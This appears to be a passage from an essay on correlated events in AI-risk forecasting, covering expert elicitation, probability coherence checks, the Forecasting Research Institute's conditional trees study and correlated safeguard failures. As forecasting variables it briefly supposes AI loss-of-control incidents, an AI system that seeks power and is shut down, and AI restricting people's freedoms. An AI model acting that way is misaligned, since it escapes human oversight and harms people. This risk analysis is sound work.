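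It also helps to ask several experts. Winkler and Clemen report in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* that averaging correlation estimates from several experts generally improves accuracy much more than averaging estimates from several methods. In a study of rainfall that Werner and colleagues describe, the people who were best at judging single quantities were not the best at judging dependence. The analyst can test experts' judgment of dependence with questions whose answers are already known, such as how closely two AI benchmarks rank the same models, and give more weight to those who do well.

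### The coherence check

The probabilities of M with and without L have to average back to its marginal probability, just as those with and without a race do:

P(M) = P(L) × P(M|L) + P(not L) × P(M|not L)

The running example passes:

0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.0875 = 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.2

Suppose someone gives the same 0.2 for L and for M, and 0.65 for M after L, but says that without a loss-of-control incident, misuse has "its normal probability" of 0.2. Their answers imply a marginal probability of 0.13 + 0.16 = 0.29 for M, which contradicts the 0.2 they gave first. This is an easy mistake to make. The first 0.2 already includes the futures in which L happens, so if M is more likely than 0.2 in those, it must be less likely than 0.2 in the rest.

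The check does not show which answer is wrong. The person could lower the last figure to 0.0875, raise P(M) to 0.29, or decide that L is weaker evidence about M than they thought. An analyst who rescales the numbers without telling the person makes that choice for them.

Some answers are worse because no probability for M without L can make them consistent. If the person had given L a probability of 0.4 and kept the 0.65, the probability of both incidents would be 0.26, which is more than the 0.2 for M as a whole. The probability of M without L would then have to be negative.

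With three or more events, the correlation for each pair can look reasonable even when the correlations are impossible together. Suppose L, M and the theft of an AI model each have probability 0.2. If L and M have a correlation of 0.9, and so do M and the theft, then L and the theft must have a correlation of at least 0.8. An expert who gives the first two correlations and also says that L and the theft are unrelated is being inconsistent.

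Averaging can also create an incoherent set of numbers from people who are each consistent:

| | P(L) | P(M given L) | P(M given not L) | P(M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Second expert | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Average of each column | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The averages in the last row imply a probability of 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.27 for M, not 0.19. The expert who thinks L would be most alarming also thinks it is unlikely, and averaging the columns separately loses that connection. Averaging the joint probabilities first, then calculating the conditional ones from them, preserves it. Here the average probability of both incidents is 0.095, so the probability of M after L is 0.095 / 0.3, or about 0.32.

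### The conditional trees study

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute ran one of the few large exercises in eliciting conditional probabilities about AI catastrophe. They looked for events in the next few decades that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

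Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term forecasts. In interviews of about an hour, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions and used one-minute forecasts to choose which to study further. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then considered the selected questions more carefully, estimating how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

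The study scores a question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. On the same scale, learning whether L happens removes 27% of the uncertainty about M in the running example, and learning whether there is a race removes 48%. The scores in the study were much lower:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
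| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, according to the superforecasters' answers. That supports interviewing experts about what would change their minds. The ranking of individual events is much less reliable, because one person's answers can determine it. One superforecaster gave the first event in the table a probability of 0.5%, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This person's score for the event was 25%, which accounts for most of the group's 3.6%.

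McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often began with incoherent answers, in which the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall. The survey software detected these and prompted forecasters to revise them. But it did not ask how likely extinction would be if the event did not happen, since that follows from the other answers. This guarantees that the numbers average correctly, but it removes a chance to find mistakes. In the running example, someone who put the probability of M given L at 95% would pass the survey's test, although their answers imply that M has a probability of only about 1% without L. They might well reject that figure if they saw it.

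The published tree for the experts shows the averaging problem. It gives the first event in the table a 37% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 31.6% if the event happens and 14.3% if it does not. Weighted by the event's probability, these average to 20.7%, but the figure at the top of the tree is 17%. The team had multiplied the group's average risk by the average factor by which experts would change their estimates, and the expert who would change theirs the most gave the event only a 5% chance.

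### Indicators without links between them

The main survey connects each event to extinction but not to the other events, so readers who see several of them happen can get badly wrong answers if they multiply the effects. In the four-incident example, one incident raises the probability of another from 20% to 65%, a factor of 3.25. Multiplying by 3.25 again after a second incident would give a third a probability of 211%. The correct figure is 79%, because the first incident has already provided most of the evidence of a race.

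McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events. The four were the first two in the table, an expert consensus that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap to make, and an AI accident that kills over a million people and gets no effective response. If all four happened, the group's estimate of extinction risk would rise by a factor of 10.7. Multiplying the separate effects from the main survey would give a factor of about 1,400, which would turn a risk of 0.25% into 350%. A few extreme answers inflate the separate averages, but multiplying even moderate effects would overstate the total if the events are evidence of the same thing.

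The 16 combinations also show how the events relate. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that the pathogen consensus and the deadly accident would both happen. Their earlier estimates for each event, 39% and 6%, would imply 2.3% if the events were independent, so the correlation appears weak. But the surveys were at least six months apart, and two people roughly quadrupled their overall estimates of extinction risk between them.

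This approach does not scale. Four events have 16 combinations, but the 13 in the main survey would have 8,192.

The trees also leave out causes that explain why an event matters. The absence of an aligned, highly capable AI by 2070 would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this absence as a sign that nobody had built such a capable AI at all. If so, the two groups may agree about how dangerous an unaligned AI would be and disagree only about whether one would exist. A branch for whether a highly capable AI exists would show whether this is the case. The interviewers also didn't require the links to be causal, so the trees can't show what preventing an event would achieve.

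### Later conditional forecasts

Later surveys condition on AI progress directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

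Someone who holds both of these views could put the risk from other causes anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on how likely they think it is that both kinds of catastrophe happen. Subtracting gives only the low end of that range. Some forecasters also thought that warning events would lead to protective rules before so many people died. A plain chain of worsening incidents leaves out this negative dependence.

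For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. They expected the risk to rise substantially if language models passed certain tests. They also estimated the risk under different safeguards, which is more useful for policy than estimating it only under different warning signs. An analyst could use these estimates to fill in a conditional probability table for the epidemic node, with AI capability and safeguards as its parents.

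### Forty-five pairs

A model with n uncertain quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated, so five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues criticize the usual assumption of independence, but they see the difficulty of modeling dependence well as a strong argument for using few parameters. Each correlation is another number to estimate, and uncertainty about these numbers can defeat the purpose of adding them. Workshop participants also doubted that the available data justify more complex models, which may look precise but depend heavily on guesses.

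The practical part of this argument is right. Nobody can think carefully about 45 correlations, and 45 separate guesses will probably contradict each other. Even a consistent set would leave most of the joint distribution unspecified.

The argument about uncertainty is weaker. Leaving out a correlation treats it as known to be exactly zero, which narrows the model's range even though the analyst has learned nothing. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that ignoring interactions can cause risk to be underestimated or overestimated.

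For two events, a guessed correlation with the right sign is more accurate than assuming zero as long as it is less than twice as large as the true correlation. This is because the probability of both L and M is 0.04 + 0.16 × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the events themselves, so the error is proportional to the distance between the guess and the true correlation. The true value here is 0.56, so any positive guess is better than assuming zero. Even a guess of 1 gives a probability of 20%, which is closer to the correct 13% than the 4% under independence.

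If the true correlation were only 0.1, a guess of 0.3 would be further off than assuming no correlation. Leaving a correlation out makes sense when there is no particular reason to expect a strong link, but not when the analyst can name a shared cause and omits it because its strength is uncertain.

### A procedure for choosing

Suppose a government will set up an emergency team if the probability that at least one of incidents L and M occurs is above 15%. It will pay for a second team, so that it can handle both incidents at once, if the probability that both occur is above 10%. The analyst starts with only the marginal probabilities, which are 20% each.

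1. **List the shared drivers.** Write down conditions that could affect several branches, such as a race between developers, the capability of AI, the difficulty of alignment and the strength of regulation. Include shared sources of error, such as one expert or one benchmark behind several estimates. With three drivers and ten quantities, there are 30 simple questions about whether this affects that, which is far easier than estimating the strength of 45 correlations. Here the list contains the race.

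2. **Compute the answer under the extremes of dependence.** Fréchet's bounds put the probability of at least one incident between 20% and 40%, and the probability of both between 0% and 20%.

3. **Model only the correlations that could change the decision.** The first team is worth having at either extreme, so that decision needs no further work. The second depends on the correlation. The probability of both reaches 10% when M has a 50% chance after L, so the analyst only needs to know whether that conditional probability is above or below 50%. People can often answer this with more confidence than they could give an exact number. If the answer is still unclear, the analyst can add the race as a common parent, which gives 65%, or use a copula if nobody can name a cause.

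4. **Check coherence.** Make sure the conditional probabilities average to the marginals, for each person and again after combining their answers. Show people the figures that their answers imply, including the ones nobody asked them for.

5. **Publish the assumptions.** For each group of branches, state whether the model treats them as independent because of evidence or only for convenience. Give the result at both extremes, the wording of the questions and the individual answers.

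Werner and colleagues looked at 53 case studies in which experts had judged dependence, and about 37% did not describe how the analysts combined the experts' answers. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, so that analysts know what to revise when circumstances change, such as when a developer releases a much more capable model.

How far to narrow the range depends on how the result will be used. A regulator enforcing a safety limit might act on the upper end without estimating the correlation at all. Someone choosing between two safeguards only needs to know which is better, and may find that the same one is better at both ends of the range.

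### Starting from independence

Meyer proposes a simpler rule in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about using language models to turn written arguments on AI risk into Bayesian networks. The analyst assumes independence, uses sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how much the result changes) to find where that assumption matters, and adds correlations there. The rule suits Meyer's project because software that extracts many networks from text needs a default. It also shares the aim of focusing effort only where it affects the conclusion.

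It works well for two rare and separate routes to disaster, where assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one disaster by at most a factor of two. Meyer also suggests computing best and worst cases when correlations are uncertain. An analyst who computes these cases for all the correlations together will usually reach the same decisions as with the procedure above.

The rule misleads when the analyst tests one thing at a time. Varying each marginal probability reveals nothing about dependence, because every correlation stays at zero. Varying one correlation at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose four safeguards each fail 20% of the time, and a developer will release an AI model only if the chance that all four fail is below 1%. Under independence, that chance is 0.16%. If two safeguards always fail together and the others stay independent, it rises to 0.2 ×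 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, which is still below the limit. This holds for each of the six pairs, so the analyst concludes that no correlation matters. But if a race drives all four failures, as in the earlier example, the chance is 8.2%, which is above the limit.

An analyst can also run a sensitivity analysis on the wrong output. In the earlier example of six routes to harm with two safeguards each, the chance of harm was 21.7% assuming independence, and the correct figure was 21.1%. An analyst who looks only at this total will see no reason to model the race. But if every route gets a third safeguard of the same kind, the independent model gives a risk of 4.7%, while the correct figure is 19.8%. Anyone using the model to decide whether to buy the extra safeguards should therefore test how the correlations affect the reduction in risk as well as the total.
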